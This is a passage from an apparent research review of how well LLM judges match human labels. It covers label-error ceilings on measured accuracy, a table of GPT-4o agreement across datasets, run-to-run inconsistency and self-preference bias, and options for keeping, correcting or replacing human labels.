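The datasets used in this comparison contained only forced human choices, so the researchers simulated the response sets, trying different values for how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They took the range of values from the language models, and nobody knows whether people fall within it. The best of the usual statistics did nearly as well as the new method until the value reached about 0.2 to 0.3, so the practical importance of the problem depends on the true value for people. Researchers could get a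 reasonable estimate by asking people for both a forced choice and a response set on about 100 items.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Mistakes in human labels also limit how high a judge can score. Suppose that each item has two possible answers, a share r of the labels is correct, and a judge is right on a share q of items. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, the formula for a win rate with random errors also gives

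agreement with the labels = q × r + (1 − q)(1 − r)

A perfect judge has q = 1, so it scores r. If a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, as the agreement between crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers implies, a perfect judge would score 75% on them.

With an estimate of r, a researcher can work backwards:

q = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

If 90% of labels are correct, a judge that matches 82% of them is also correct about 90% of the time.

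This correction fails if the judge makes the same mistakes as the evaluators. Suppose again that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Judge C is right on 90% of items, and its mistakes are unrelated to the evaluators', so it matches 70% of the labels. Judge D is right on only 80% of items, but it is wrong only where the evaluators were also wrong. It matches all the correct labels, which are 75% of the total, and wrong labels that make up another 20%, so it scores 95%, far higher than C, despite being less accurate.

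Hardy (2025) examines this problem in *All that Glitters*, which compares ratings of classroom teaching from experts, GPT models and smaller language models. The experts' ratings had very low reliability. Hardy argues that common measures of label quality can miss errors in human labels, and that these errors can hide whether a model is accurate, biased or useful. For numerical ratings, the usual formula for the effect of unreliability is

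observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of judge)

If two experts' ratings of the same lessons correlate at 0.4, a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, and even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only √0.4 = 0.63. Averaging four experts' ratings raises the reliability to 0.73 and the maximum correlation to 0.85. A model's poor score against one expert may therefore be largely due to inconsistency in that expert's ratings. But a model that learns a bias the experts share will still score well.

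Agreement on matters of taste also has a ceiling, even if every evaluator reports their preference perfectly. Suppose people split 60–40 on half of the pairs and 90–10 on the other half. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite matches a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, the highest rate possible with a single answer per pair. Two randomly chosen people match only 67% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another without having better taste than anyone. This weakens James's argument that high reliability allows LLM judges to challenge human labels as the standard.

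### How closely LLM judges match people

The largest comparison of LLM judges with human labels is by Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They gave 11 language models more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets, usually with the instructions that the human evaluators had received. This selection shows the results for GPT-4o, one of the best models in the comparison, alongside how well a single human evaluator matched the combined human answer:

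| Dataset | What evaluators judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Whether summaries are factually consistent | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical Chat | Chatbot dialogue, by category | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe-generation | Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| NewsRoom | Quality of news summaries | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
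| WMT 2020 | English–German translations | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Bavaresco and colleagues call the last column an upper bound, but GPT-4o exceeded it for recipes. The column shows a typical person's score, which is lower than a better judge could reach because that person makes mistakes. The score can also overstate how well people judge. If the combined answer includes the person's own, three people tossing coins over yes-or-no questions would each match their majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5.

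The models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts on numerical ratings, and agreed with people more on human-written text than on generated text. The researchers suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. They warn that models and people can agree because they share a bias, and recommend checking a model against human labels for each new task.

The models are now out of date, but recent results still vary from task to task. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared labels from four newer models with labels that people had agreed on, using conversations with an AI system meant to help people reflect. For whether the system had asked an open question, the models' kappas were between 0.70 and 1.00, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate. For whether it had challenged the person, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.85 while the others were between 0.20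 and 0.39. For insight, the best kappa was 0.50. The researchers had decided in advance to choose a model separately for each label and to require that it match human reliability. This is a better rule than trusting one model for everything, although choosing the best of four models on the same items used to score them slightly overstates how well the chosen model performs.

An LLM judge can also get the totals right while getting many individual items wrong. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), three models' combined verdicts gave Llama 3.1 70B a 66% win rate against a smaller version, close to the 63% that people gave it. But people and models agreed on only 74 of the 100 comparisons (a kappa of about 0.43). The win rates were close because disagreements in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The models' verdicts might be good enough to rank these two systems, but they would be poor labels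 for training a reward model.

Validating an AI judge against human scores is circular if the AI's opinion helped shape those scores. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos, and a researcher set the correct scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. If those comments influenced the researcher, the AI would look more accurate. *EduPanel* therefore also compared the AI with an average of the scores the experts gave before seeing its output.

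### Errors of the LLM judges themselves

LLM judges don't always give the same verdict when they judge an item again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same items three times with the same instructions. On MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of cases, so any two of its runs matched at most 74% of the time on average. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 68% of their preferences, so it isn't clear that they would have been more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks lack the human self-agreement data needed to make the comparison.

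Inconsistency is the easier fault to fix, because it is easy to ask a model the same question again. When the three models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also made the models' answers repeatable by removing the randomness in their word choice, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They conclude that this method hurts accuracy, but the drop was no larger than the typical variation between runs.

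Repeating a judgment doesn't remove a model's stable biases, such as favoring a certain position or its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should total 100%, since only one option is correct, but they totaled 135% to 243% when the answers were attributed to a user and 198% to 315% when they were attributed to the model itself. This is a reason not to let a model judge its own responses, at least without hiding who wrote them.

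In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels saying whether a person or an AI had written a comment affected people's judgments of its logic more than models' judgments. But the models were more confident than people, even about comments that contained a fallacy.

### Keeping, correcting or replacing human labels

The best argument for keeping human labels as the standard is that human judgment is the only thing to measure in matters of taste and wherever a community has the authority to decide how a system should behave. The argument doesn't extend to questions that evaluators would answer differently if they knew more. For example, the people who marked few errors in the assertive responses presumably didn't want to be misled.

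Another approach is to keep the labels but estimate and correct their errors. This uses the large amount of existing human data, and experts need to check only a small part of it. Suppose that crowd workers find factual errors in 2% of 1,000 responses. Experts then check a random 100 and find an error rate 20 percentage points higher than the crowd workers did. The corrected estimate is 22%, give or take about eight points. The correction applies only to similar responses, since Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between crowd workers and experts changes with the tone of the text. It also doesn't remove any mistakes that the experts share.

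Replacing labels with outcomes or automatic checks, such as running a program, avoids this dependence on opinion. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) found that models' ratings of classroom transcripts correlated with human ratings better than the average human rater's did. This could mean only that the models made fewer random errors. The models' combined scores also aligned with how much students learned, which is better evidence of validity because it doesn't depend on the raters' opinions. But student learning depends on many things besides the teacher, outcomes can take months to appear, and someone has to decide which outcomes count.

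Dropping the single correct answer makes most sense when people can reasonably disagree or find several answers acceptable. It lets users of the data decide how to handle ambiguous cases. But it takes more work, since evaluators have to consider every option, and an evaluator who ticks them all can never be wrong. Applying this approach to questions of fact is a mistake. If 30% of evaluators say that England won Euro 2024, a model that gives England a 30% chance matches the evaluators but is still wrong, because Spain won.

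These approaches conflict less when researchers stop asking for one overall score. For the question about a medicine, they can check the dose against a reference, have several clinicians judge the advice, and ask patients which version is easier to read. To combine the results, people still have to decide how much readability matters compared with better advice.
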